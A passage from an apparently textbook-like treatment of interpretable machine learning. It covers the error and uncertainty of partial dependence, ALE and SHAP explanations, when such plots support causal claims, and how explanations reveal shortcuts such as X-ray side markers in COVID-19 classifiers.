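Partial dependence ignores the correlation between x₁ and x₂. ALE adds up the effects of small steps in x₁, each taken at the values of x₂ that usually occur with that value of x₁. The M-plot also includes the effect of x₂ changing along with x₁. All three correctly describe f*, so an analyst has to choose one before it makes sense to ask how large the error is.

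### Four sources of error

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, define the true partial dependence as the partial dependence of f*. The plot of a trained model is then an estimate of it, with a bias and a variance like any other estimate. Heiß and colleagues extend the analysis to the curve that software actually draws from a finite sample. At any one value of the feature,

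expected squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

The expectation is over both the training data and the data used to draw the curve.

- Model bias is the gap between f* and the average of the functions that training would return on many different training sets. For partial dependence, the gap at u is averaged over the other features.
- Estimation bias is the average gap between the drawn curve and the model's exact curve. For partial dependence, it is zero on data that training did not use. ALE can have some even then, because the number of intervals is finite and some may be empty.
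- Model variance measures how much the exact curve changes from one training set to the next.
- Estimation variance measures how much the drawn curve changes with the sample used to draw it.

For partial dependence, the estimation variance is the variance across cases of their individual curves at u, divided by n. In the test function, a case's curve, shifted to have mean zero, has height 2 + 2x₂ at x₁ = 2. The variance of this height is 4, so with 250 cases the standard error is √(4/250), or about 0.13. If x₁ did not interact with x₂, all the shifted curves would coincide and the estimation variance would be zero. ALE needs more data because each interval uses only its own cases. Its estimation variance is roughly proportional to K/n.

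### Training data, held-out data or cross-validation

Analysts disagree about which data to use for these plots. Training data are more plentiful, but an overfitted model may behave unusually on the cases it was fitted to. Heiß and colleagues compared three strategies:

- train on all the cases and draw the curve from the same cases;
- train on 80% and draw the curve from the other 20%;
- use five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models on 80% each, draws each model's curve from the 20% it did not see, and averages the five curves.

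They simulated data from three known functions, with 1,250 or 10,000 cases and at most seven features. The models were XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features. They tuned one version of each model properly and set the other to overfit. They repeated every combination 30 times with new data.

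Computing the partial dependence curves from training data added no noticeable bias, even for the overfitted models. The strategies differed mainly in variance, for example for x₂ in the test function with XGBoost and 1,250 cases.

| Variance of the curve for x₂ | Training data | Held-out 20% | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, tuned | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Partial dependence, overfitted | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.129 |
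| ALE, tuned | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| ALE, overfitted | 0.101 | 0.602 | 0.099 |

ALE did worst on held-out data because 250 cases spread over about 100 intervals leave only two or three in each. The held-out strategy was also at a disadvantage because its model was trained on fewer cases. Cross-validation uses every case to draw the curve and also averages over five models, which helps most when single models are unstable. Heiß and colleagues conclude that training data are safe in practice, and that cross-validation is better if the model may be overfitted. This advice doesn't apply to permutation importance, which compares losses and therefore needs unseen data.

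The choice of data mattered much less than the model's bias. For the tuned XGBoost model, the partial dependence curve for x₁ on held-out data had a mean squared error of 0.301, of which 96% was squared bias. With 10,000 cases, the error fell to 0.180 and the share from squared bias rose to 98%. Extrapolation is a likely cause of this bias, because the plot averages over records such as x₁ = 2 with x₂ = −2, which almost never occur at a correlation of 0.9. ALE avoids these records, and its squared bias for the same feature was 0.022 with 1,250 cases. The tuned additive model could represent the true function exactly, and its partial dependence curve had a total error of 0.009.

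### An interval from ten refits

Suppose an analyst trains a model ten times, each time on a random 80% of the data, and uses the other 20% to compute the height of a partial dependence curve at one value of a feature. The ten heights have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the refits were independent, the standard error of the mean would be 0.5/√10 = 0.158. The t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 2.26 for 95% confidence, so the interval would be 2.0 ± 0.36.

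The refits are not independent, because any two of the training sets have about 80% of their cases in common. Molnar and colleagues adopt a correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed for estimates of test error:

variance of the mean = (1/m + n_test/n_train) · S²

Here m is the number of refits and S is the standard deviation of their estimates. With an 80/20 split, the variance is (0.1 + 0.25) × 0.25 = 0.0875, so the standard error is 0.296 and the interval is 2.0 ± 0.67, nearly twice as wide.

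The correction also prevents an analyst from making the estimate look more certain just by refitting the model more times. A thousand refits would shrink the uncorrected interval to ±0.03, even though the dataset is no larger. The corrected interval would stay at about ±0.49.

Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data with 15 refits, each trained on about 63% of the cases. They repeated each experiment 10,000 times. When every refit used new data, the nominal 95% intervals for partial dependence had 95% coverage. When the refits shared 1,000 cases, coverage was much lower.

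| Model and true function | Subsamples, uncorrected | Subsamples, corrected | Bootstrap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, linear | 33% | 80% | 89% |
| Random forest, non-linear | 36% | 83% | 86% |
| Decision tree, non-linear | 51% | 94% | 97% |

The bootstrap draws training cases with replacement and usually gave wider intervals that were more likely to contain the true value. For the permutation importance of linear models, even the corrected intervals contained the true value only 59% to 68% of the time with 1,000 cases. Molnar and colleagues recommend the correction as the best available method and suggest refitting the model about 15 times.

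The correction can fall short when refits are more strongly correlated than it assumes. If any two refits have correlation ρ, the right factor in front of S² is 1/m + ρ/(1 − ρ). The correction in effect sets ρ to the test share, here 0.2. But if an estimate behaves like a plain average of its training cases, refits that share 80% of those cases have a correlation of 0.8, and the interval would have to be ±2.3. This may be why the linear models did worst, and it suggests treating ±0.67 as a lower limit on the uncertainty for very stable models.

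Still, refitting can correct a false impression left by a single fit. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest to predict heart disease in 918 patients. In a single forest, cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram had high importance, but in the average over 15 refits, sex and a measurement taken during exercise ranked above them. Only two features, the type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram, had intervals that excluded zero. A bump around age 50 in the single forest's plot was smoother in the average, so it was partly an accident of that fit.

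### Why refitting does not reveal model bias

The spread of the refits measures how far they are from their own average. It doesn't include errors they all share, so neither ±0.36 nor ±0.67 accounts for model bias. In the earlier example of straight lines fitted to x², the refits would give about 0.83 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. With more data, the interval would narrow around 0.83 and eventually exclude the true value. The coverage figures in the table have the same limitation, because they measure how often an interval contains the average learned curve, not the curve of f*.

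Molnar and colleagues prove that the partial dependence is unbiased if the learned functions equal f* on average. Freiesleben and colleagues, who need the same assumption for Laura's intervals, call it strong and untestable. Some methods violate it by design, such as the lasso, which introduces some bias to reduce variance.

Large datasets don't guarantee that the bias is small. Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, simulated data from 12 functions, with 50,000 and 500,000 cases, and compared the models' partial dependence plots with the true ones. Random forests, XGBoost and neural networks all showed bias, even when the features were uncorrelated. The bias shrank with more data but remained a concern. Neural networks were less biased for smooth functions, while XGBoost captured jumps and sharp turns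 better.

Because the biases differ, it makes sense to repeat the analysis with another type of model. If a neural network and XGBoost predict equally well but their intervals for the same curve don't overlap, at least one of them is probably biased. If the intervals do overlap, that is weaker evidence that neither model is biased.

### Importance defined on the target function

Williamson and colleagues define a feature's importance without reference to any trained model. Let V(f) measure how well f predicts, for instance by its accuracy or by R², the share of the outcome's variance that it accounts for. The importance of a set of features s is

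ψ = V(f*) − V(f*₋ₛ)

where f* is the best possible predictor under V, and f*₋ₛ is the best one that ignores the features in s. Under R², ψ is the rise in the lowest mean squared error without those features, divided by the variance of the outcome. As with dropping a feature and refitting, each of two duplicate columns gets zero, so it is worth testing related features as a group. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same definition.

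To estimate ψ, the analyst trains one flexible model with the features and another without them, and compares their performance on unseen data. The extra training is hard to avoid when features are correlated. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes this point in its subtitle, "Variable Importance Requires at least One More Model".

Model error matters less here than for a curve, because f* is the function that maximises V. Near a maximum, small changes in f barely change V. Under R²,

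V(f*) − V(f) = E[ (f(X) − f*(X))² ] / Var(Y)

If predictions are typically wrong by a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation, V is only 0.01 too low. The two models' errors also partly cancel in the difference. Williamson and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the interval for a non-zero ψ is valid in large samples if the typical prediction error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The square of that error then shrinks faster than the sampling error, which is of order n^(−1/2). So this interval, unlike a refitting interval, is for a property of f*.

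The condition on the prediction error is hard to meet, however. At the rate Jiao and colleagues reviewed for smooth targets, the excess risk shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) only if there are fewer than 2β features, which means at most three when f* has smoothness β = 2. To keep the prediction error low, Williamson and colleagues combine several types of model in an ensemble and choose the weights by cross-validation.

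They also use cross-fitting, where they evaluate models on each part of the data after training them on the other parts. In their simulations, the intervals from random forests and from the ensemble had poor coverage without cross-fitting, but coverage approached 95% with it as the sample grew.

A feature with no importance needs extra care. The two models are then nearly the same, so on shared test cases both the difference in performance and its standard error shrink towards zero, and the usual test breaks down. The remedy is to evaluate the two models on separate halves of the data. For example, suppose the full model is right on 80% of 1,000 cases and the reduced model on 76% of another 1,000. The difference is 0.04 with a standard error of

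√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 1000 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 1000 ) ≈ 0.0185

and the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.076. The feature has some importance, but the data don't show that it exceeds 0.02. In large samples, even trivial features become statistically significant, so Williamson and colleagues suggest testing against a threshold of this kind.

The method was applied to 611 HIV viruses to find which groups of features in the viral protein predict resistance to an antibody. The sites where the virus binds to the CD4 receptor on human cells were among the five most important groups, with a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁹ when performance was measured by AUC. This agreed with laboratory experiments in which changes at these sites altered the virus's sensitivity. Using accuracy instead of AUC gave a similar ranking but quite different importance values and p-values.

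### Uncertainty from filled-in data

All these intervals treat the recorded features as known. In practice, analysts often fill in missing values before training, which is called imputation, and then treat the guesses as observations. Multiple imputation instead fills in the gaps several times with different plausible values, repeats the whole analysis on each completed dataset, and pools the results:

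total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) · B

W is the average variance within a completed dataset, B is the variance of the estimates between datasets, and M is the number of datasets. If the interval of ±0.67 came from data with missing values, W would be 0.0875. With M = 20 and B = 0.04, the total variance would be 0.1295, and the interval would widen to about ±0.81 with the same multiplier.

In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) removed 10%, 20% or 40% of the values from simulated datasets of 1,000 cases and computed refitting intervals for partial dependence, permutation importance and SHAP importance. Single imputation gave intervals that were too narrow, and in most settings only multiple imputation came close to 95% coverage. Part of this success may be luck, because in their experiments multiple imputation tended to overstate the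 variance and the bootstrap tended to understate it, and these errors might not cancel in other data.

Replacing missing values with the feature's mean was especially harmful, because it also biases the importance scores. Suppose a linear model has one feature, and 40% of that feature's values are missing at random. Filling in the mean leaves the slope unchanged but cuts the feature's variance by 40%, so its permutation importance falls by the same proportion. The intervals for permutation importance even became narrower as the share of missing data increased.

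Golchian and Wright saw the same problem after deleting 40% of the values at random from data on 1,599 red wines. Mean imputation raised the mean squared error of the quality predictions only from 0.41 to 0.48, but it drastically understated the importance of alcohol, the most important feature.

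## Judging claims that an explanation reveals how the world works

The five-step method produces an interval for an association, such as the association between two school grades. Many researchers skip those steps and simply train a model, compute SHAP values and report the result as a fact about customers or markets, often with advice on what to change.

### How common the practice is

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They found that 42.5% of the papers inferred what raises the real outcome from what raises the model's prediction, for instance by reading a positive SHAP value as a sign that the feature promotes the outcome. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

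Human coders and a language model classified the papers. They did not count papers that explicitly limited their explanations to the model, so the count is conservative in that respect. But outside the leading journals, Wang and colleagues stopped searching once they had 150 suitable papers, so the percentage describes their sample, not the whole literature. They also counted "X is associated with higher Y" as a misreading, although it claims much less than "X raises Y". SHAP values alone don't support even the weaker claim, because a suppressor can have a high SHAP value without being associated with the outcome. A simple correlation might support it, though, so some of the 77 papers may have drawn a true conclusion from the wrong evidence.

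### A test with known answers

Wang and colleagues tested how often such conclusions are right by simulating 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, so they knew the true rule t that produced the outcomes. This rule was a randomly weighted sum of the features, some of their squares and some products of pairs of features. The datasets covered every combination of 10, 20 or 30 features, 0, 5 or 10 squares, 0, 5 or 10 products, and a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1 between one pair of features. For each dataset, they tuned several types of model, kept the best one and compared its explanations with t on two measures.

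Direction alignment concerns one feature at a time. Let e(x) be the feature's SHAP value for case x, and let x′ be the same case with that feature shifted and the others unchanged. The explanation has the right direction if

e(x′) − e(x) and t(x′) − t(x) have the same sign

or, where t hardly changes, if e hardly changes either. The measure is the share of cases and shifts that pass, so tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The shifts were one, two or three standard deviations up or down. LIME returns slopes, so for LIME the explained change is the slope times a small shift.

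Strength alignment concerns the order of importance. The analyst ranks the d features by their mean absolute SHAP value in the trained model, then ranks them again by their mean absolute SHAP value in t itself. If Dⱼ is the difference between feature j's two ranks, the measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

1 − 6·Σ Dⱼ² / (d(d² − 1))

Identical orders score 1, and unrelated orders score about 0. With five features, swapping the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth gives a score of 1 − 6 × 10/120 = 0.5.

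On average, both methods did well, and SHAP did better than LIME, but both measures had a long tail of poor results. On the worst datasets, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5. LIME's direction alignment also fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. An analyst with a single real dataset can't tell whether it belongs to the tail, and so can't rely on the good average.

Wang and colleagues trained models with test accuracies from 70% to 90% on each dataset and found that SHAP's direction alignment rose by about 0.10 with every extra five percentage points of accuracy. But accuracy was not enough, because similarly accurate models could still rank the same feature differently. The researchers compared the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within 3% of one another. In one dataset with 20 features, one of these models ranked a feature first and another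 ranked it eleventh, though the usual disagreement was about two places out of 20.

Correlation between features did more harm than any other property of the data, but part of this result follows from the study's design. A correlation of 1 makes two features identical, yet t gives each its own random weight, so no method could recover those weights from the data, as with the two identical blood-test columns. This applies to 27 of the 81 datasets.

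The most practically useful finding is a warning sign that an analyst can compute without knowing the truth. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues measured how similarly the ten good models ranked the features and how often they predicted the same class. They then correlated each kind of agreement with alignment across the datasets.

| Agreement among good models | Correlation with strength alignment | Correlation with direction alignment |
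|---|---|---|
| SHAP rankings | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Predictions (SHAP) | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| LIME rankings | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Predictions (LIME) | 0.02 | 0.13 |

If good models rank the features alike, the ranking is probably close to the true one, but their agreement is much weaker evidence about the direction of each effect. Agreement on predictions is almost no evidence about the ranking. It is unclear whether averaging the ten models' explanations helps. Averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment according to the paper's main text, but made it significantly worse according to the appendix.

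### What these simulations leave out

The same procedure generated all 81 datasets, which have little noise and at most one pair of correlated features. Real business data have many correlated features, so the share of failures on these datasets is not an estimate of the share in published studies.

The strength measure also applies SHAP to both the trained model and t, so it detects differences between them but not faults in SHAP. If SHAP gives a suppressor too much credit in t and the same credit in the trained model, the model still gets a perfect score.

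The most important omission from the simulations is hidden causes. Apart from a little random noise, every cause of the outcome is a recorded feature, so t(x′) − t(x) is also the effect on the outcome of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. In the blood-test example, where severity of illness is not recorded, the explanations of all good models would agree almost perfectly on 1,500 euros per test, although the true effect is 20 euros. Agreement between models can show that the data determine an association well, but not what produces it. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and then testing them by other methods.

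### Why accuracy and faithfulness do not establish a mechanism

Oh and Jin argue that no improvement in accuracy or faithfulness can close this gap. A scientist checks accuracy by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. A claim about mechanism requires that the model reach its outputs in the way the world does, but neither comparison uses any information about how the world produces outcomes. They work through three situations in which the model agrees increasingly with the world.

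Networks that detected an infection in chest X-rays relied partly on markers labelling the left and right sides of the body. This confound did not hold at new hospitals, where the networks did much worse. The explanations were faithful to the networks, but they showed the markers in the same way as the cloudy areas of the lungs. Recognising the markers as spurious required knowing where the images came from.

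A confound can hold in all the data anyone can reach. Suppose that staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones in every hospital that anyone can test. One model detects the disease and another detects the position. They make identical predictions on every available image, so they get the same score on any metric computed from those predictions. Adding another hospital helps only if its staff have different habits. Telling the models apart requires a case outside the available data, such as a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. Someone has to create one by editing an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both require knowledge of the world, such as which edit changes the disease without changing the position.

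The two models would have different explanations, though, so an analyst who trained both would learn that the data do not settle the question. This is a reason to search for good models that rely on different features. But the search may miss one of them if training always favours the easier cue, and finding both would not show which is right.

*A model that agrees everywhere.* Two programs can compute the same function by different steps. One program for factorials keeps a running product as it counts up from 1, while another counts down from the input and postpones every multiplication until it reaches 1. If a natural process worked in one of these ways, both programs would predict its results perfectly, but only a faithful description of the matching program would also be true of the process. A scientist with either program would have the same evidence, namely that the model is perfectly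 accurate and the explanation is perfectly faithful to it. Oh and Jin conclude that a scientist who had the matching program would be right about the process by luck.

This last argument seems convincing for claims about inner workings but not for every causal claim. If "everywhere" includes inputs that someone has set deliberately, a model that is right everywhere also correctly predicts how the outcome would respond to a change in one feature with the others held fixed, which is often what people want from a feature score. Oh and Jin use "structure" for causal, mechanistic and counterfactual organisation alike, but perfect agreement of this kind leaves only the mechanism undetermined. The serious obstacle to claims about the effects of features is confounding.

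Oh and Jin also answer the objection that an analyst could build causal knowledge into the model, for example by forcing a network to represent the disease before it predicts the diagnosis, so that it can't use the position instead. They reply that the structure then comes from the analyst, not the explanation, and that the network can still carry out each step in a way that has no counterpart in the patient. A report on such a model should therefore list the built-in structure as an assumption rather than a finding, though this is no argument against building one.

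### Understanding, reliability and association

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan is more optimistic about what scientists can learn from opaque models. Sullivan starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a grid represent two groups of residents. A coin moves to the nearest free square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The grid ends up segregated, although each resident wanted only 30% of their neighbours to be like them. This is a how-possibly explanation, because it identifies something that could cause segregation. A how-actually explanation of segregation in a real city also needs evidence that such preferences drive where people move, and researchers provided limited evidence of this only many years later.

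Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding far more than opacity does. For example, people can learn from Schelling's model without knowing whether it ran on a computer or a checkerboard. In later work, Sullivan adds that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, unlike its inner details.

This agrees with Oh and Jin on the main point, because the evidence that reduces link uncertainty comes from outside the model. They are stricter about models that lack such evidence. They think even a how-possibly claim needs some outside support, since a faithful explanation may list accidents of the dataset next to plausible causes. Schelling's model seems an easier case than a neural network. Schelling wrote the rule about preferences, so the proposed cause was clear from the start, but a feature that a network relies on may not correspond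 to any cause a scientist could name.

Sullivan compares machine learning models to toy models. In reply, *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) treats them as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in observations without deriving them from a mechanism. If Jensen's comparison is better, a trained model includes no proposed mechanism until a scientist adds one.

The philosopher Juan Durán defends a reliabilist position, on which a belief can be justified because a reliable method produced it. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. A hospital can be justified in expecting a bill of about 8,000 euros without knowing why the model is usually right. But a record of correct predictions does not show that a method's claims about causes are reliable. A reliabilist could respond by asking for a record of tested causal claims. If researchers had tested a hundred causal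 claims from SHAP charts in experiments and confirmed ninety, the next claim from a similar study would deserve some trust. The simulations by Wang and colleagues are a small start on such a record, but only for data without hidden causes. The record would be evidence from outside the model, so it would not contradict Oh and Jin.

Researchers who infer only associations need to show much less. The claim from the Portuguese school data, for example, is only about average grades, not about whether one subject helps with the other. The argument about mechanism does not affect this claim, because Oh and Jin exclude merely predictive regularities from what they call structure. The claim still requires a small model error, an interval and a statement of which students it covers. In the X-ray example, "position predicts the diagnosis in these hospitals" would be a sound finding.

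### When a partial dependence plot shows an effect

With further assumptions, some plots can support a causal claim. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from a coincidence between two formulas. Under squared error, the partial dependence of f* on feature X₁ is

PD(u) = E[ E[Y | X₁ = u, X_rest] ]

where the outer average runs over the overall distribution of the other features. The back-door adjustment, a formula by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has the same right-hand side. It gives E[Y | do(X₁ = u)], the average outcome if someone set X₁ to u for every case.

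The plot therefore shows the effect of X₁ if the other features satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion. The criterion refers to a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and has two parts:

1. X₁ does not affect any of the other features, directly or through intermediate steps.
2. The other features block every back-door path. A back-door path is a route from X₁ to the outcome, along arrows in either direction, whose first arrow points into X₁.

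Most back-door paths run through a common cause, and recording that cause blocks the path. In the blood-test example, recording severity of illness blocks the path, so the plot's slope falls from 1,500 euros per test to the true effect of 20 euros.

Recording more features can also open a path. Suppose now that severity does not affect the number of tests, but cautious doctors order more. A patient goes to an observation ward if the illness is severe or the doctor is cautious. On that ward, the patients of cautious doctors are less sick on average than the other patients, since some are there only because their doctor is cautious. If the record includes the ward but neither the severity nor the doctor, patients on the ward with more tests will tend to have lower bills than other patients there. The plot can then slope downwards even though every test adds 20 euros.

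Zhao and Hastie apply the criterion to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In their plots, price hardly depends on air pollution until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where the price drops. To read this pattern as an effect of pollution, they assume that pollution does not affect the other recorded features, such as crime and the number of rooms, and that those features block every back-door path. The first assumption is fairly plausible, but the second is hard to check, and they leave open whether the drop is causal.

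The plot for another feature of the same model may not support the same interpretation. Distance from the city's employment centres probably affects crime and pollution, so it violates the criterion. Houses further out cost more on average, yet the partial dependence plot slopes down, with most of the drop very close to the centres. To see how both can be true, suppose in a simplified example with made-up numbers that each extra kilometre lowers the price by 2 thousand dollars when all else is equal, but also lowers crime by one unit, and that each unit of crime lowers the price by 3 thousand. The total effect of a kilometre is −2 + 3 = +1 thousand dollars, but the partial dependence plot has a slope of −2 because the software leaves crime at its recorded values.

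*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) gives the general result that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, the changes in the model's output when one feature changes and the others keep their existing values. It also defines a total dependence plot, in which the other features respond to the change. Drawing one requires a causal model of how the features affect each other.

Reading the plot causally requires the back-door criterion to hold, a model that predicts well, and data that cover the combinations of features the plot averages over. People who collect data for prediction rarely choose features with the back-door criterion in mind. Zhao and Hastie stress that these plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

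### Evidence from outside the model

Outside evidence is useful if it would probably have come out differently had the hypothesis been false. In the positioning example, more images from the same hospitals fail this test because both hypotheses predict the same images, and a more faithful explanation fails it too.

Sometimes knowing how the data arose is enough to judge a causal claim. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The risk was lower because of a policy of admitting these patients directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Anyone who knew the policy could reject the idea that asthma protects people, without an experiment.

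Observational studies designed to estimate effects can give positive support. Wang and colleagues cite one that used SHAP to find features that predict restaurant survival, then estimated those features' effects with causal forests, a method built for estimating treatment effects. With observational data, this method still assumes that the recorded features account for all common causes. A randomised experiment does not need this assumption, because assigning the treatment by chance removes every back-door path, including those nobody has thought of.

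In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) tested hypotheses from SHAP at a Swiss factory that makes power transistors. They had records of 1,197 production batches, with 3,614 measurements from 200 processes. They trained a model of many small decision trees to predict the yield (the share of working chips, which the factory rescaled to run from 0 to 100). They then ranked the processes by adding up the mean absolute SHAP values of each one's measurements. Process 25 came first, with 4.18, and process 166 came second, with 2.30. In both processes, the SHAP values were much lower for batches that had gone through certain machines. They hypothesised that using the best machine in each of these two processes would raise the yield.

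The factory split 24 new wafers into four groups of six and treated them identically except for the machines used. "Worst" and "best" in the table refer to the machines' average SHAP values.

| Machine in process 25 | Machine in process 166 | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
| Best | Worst | 50.6 |
| Worst | Best | 85.7 |
| Best | Best | 86.0 |

The experiment confirmed that changing the machines raises the yield: changing both added 47.8 points, nearly four times the standard deviation between ordinary batches. It was a single small experiment without error bars, and the evidence for process 25 alone is much weaker. But the engineers also found physical causes. The poor machines in process 25 contaminated the wafers with particles, and a loading mechanism in process 166 scratched them. The factory later applied the method to another product, whose yield loss fell by 51.3% after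 two changes, although a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes.

The confirmed claim is about machines, whereas SHAP assigned credit to individual measurements. Nobody could set those measurements directly, so the experiment did not test whether any of them affects the yield.

The experiment did not confirm the order of importance. Someone using the SHAP totals to choose the most helpful change would have started with process 25. Changing its machine gained 12.4 points, compared with 47.5 for process 166. Once process 166 had the better machine, changing the machine in process 25 gained only 0.3 points. The differences in average SHAP value between the same machines had suggested gains of about 16 and 15 points. Senoner and colleagues explain that the factory had used the poor machines in process 25 more often, so these accounted for more of the past variation in yield.

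A simpler model would have misled the factory more seriously. When Senoner and colleagues fitted a lasso to the same records, every measurement from process 166 had a coefficient of zero. A manager who concluded from this that the process had no influence would have kept using the machines that caused the scratches.

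## Using explanations to find that a model has learned a shortcut

The engineers at the transistor factory used a model to learn about their machines, whereas an auditor usually uses knowledge of the world to find faults in a model. A model can be unfit for use because the learned function f̂ is far from the target f*, or because f̂ is close to an f* that is itself wrong for the purpose. The second fault arises when the training data contain a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in those data for reasons that do not hold where people will use the model.

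### Why test accuracy misses a shortcut

Suppose half the patients in a collection of chest X-rays have a disease. A shadow on the lung indicates the right diagnosis for 80% of all the patients. A letter printed in the corner of the image indicates it for 95%, because the hospital sent most of its sick patients to one machine. If the errors of the two signs are unrelated, the letter outweighs the shadow whenever they disagree, because the letter's odds of being right are 19 to 1 and the shadow's are 4 to 1. Under 0-1 loss, the prediction of f* therefore always matches the letter.

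On a test set from the same hospital, a model that follows the letter scores 95% and one that follows the shadow scores 80%. An analyst who chooses by test accuracy picks the first. At a new hospital where the letter is unrelated to the disease, that model scores 50%, while the one that follows the shadow still scores 80%. Better training would not help, because the excess risk is already zero. If poor training had instead produced a model that scored 65%, the analyst could have seen the problem on the original test set, where the model that follows the shadow scores 80%.

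Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, point out that validation and test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data. They also note that neural networks tend to rely on features that are easy to fit, so a network may use a shortcut even when a subtler feature would predict better. Researchers call this reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

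### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images from journal figures and websites with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. A network could therefore do equally well on this data by recognising the disease or by recognising the source, as with the two identical blood-test columns.

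A second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on. On images from the other dataset, the AUC was 0.76 or 0.70, depending on which dataset they were trained on. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over chance.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals, so the size of the network did not cause the drop. The drop also persisted when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the two datasets used the label are unlikely to explain it.

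To find the shortcuts, they drew saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its attribution. They used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many comparison images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the letters that mark the left and right sides of the body, added arrows, the image corners, the diaphragm or the shoulders. They also trained a pair of generative networks to turn negative images into positive-looking ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, the letters and the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the converted images to the new class, so the changes together included most of what the classifiers used, but this does not show which changes mattered.

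They therefore edited single features by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, and in another negative image they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in positive images. As a control, they made 1,000 edits with random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Log-odds of COVID-19 | Probability | Random edits with a larger effect |
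|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image's marker placed in positive image | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Positive image's marker placed in negative image | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up in negative image | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

One small printed marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. None of the three edits changes the class at a cut-off of 50%, so an auditor who recorded only the classes would have missed the effect. The table covers individual images, and how much the model relies on a shortcut can vary between them. In an article by the Allen School (2021), the three researchers' own computer science school, Janizek warned that such a system can seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that its problems become clear only across many.

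Testing at a new hospital does not reveal every shortcut either. Patients' positions differed in both datasets, and networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so part of the remaining performance may come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence about the markers, because they did not measure how much the networks relied on sex or beam direction.

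### A true pattern that is dangerous to act on

The pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma came from a mid-1990s project to decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers risk, and the team reasoned that the networks must have learned this too. They knew ways to correct it, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the networks contained.

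The pattern was true of the data, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. The target f*(x) is the probability of death for patients with record x under the care such patients receive. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs a different quantity, the probability of death if the patient goes home.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care but 30% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. A perfect model predicts these risks of 5% and 11%, and it passes any test on new patients, including those at other hospitals that treat asthma patients the same way. But if a hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the asthma patients go home and 30% of them die. Asthma stops predicting low risk only when someone uses the prediction to change patients' care. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends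 Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that an insurer who wants to predict outcomes under the usual care can use the same model safely.

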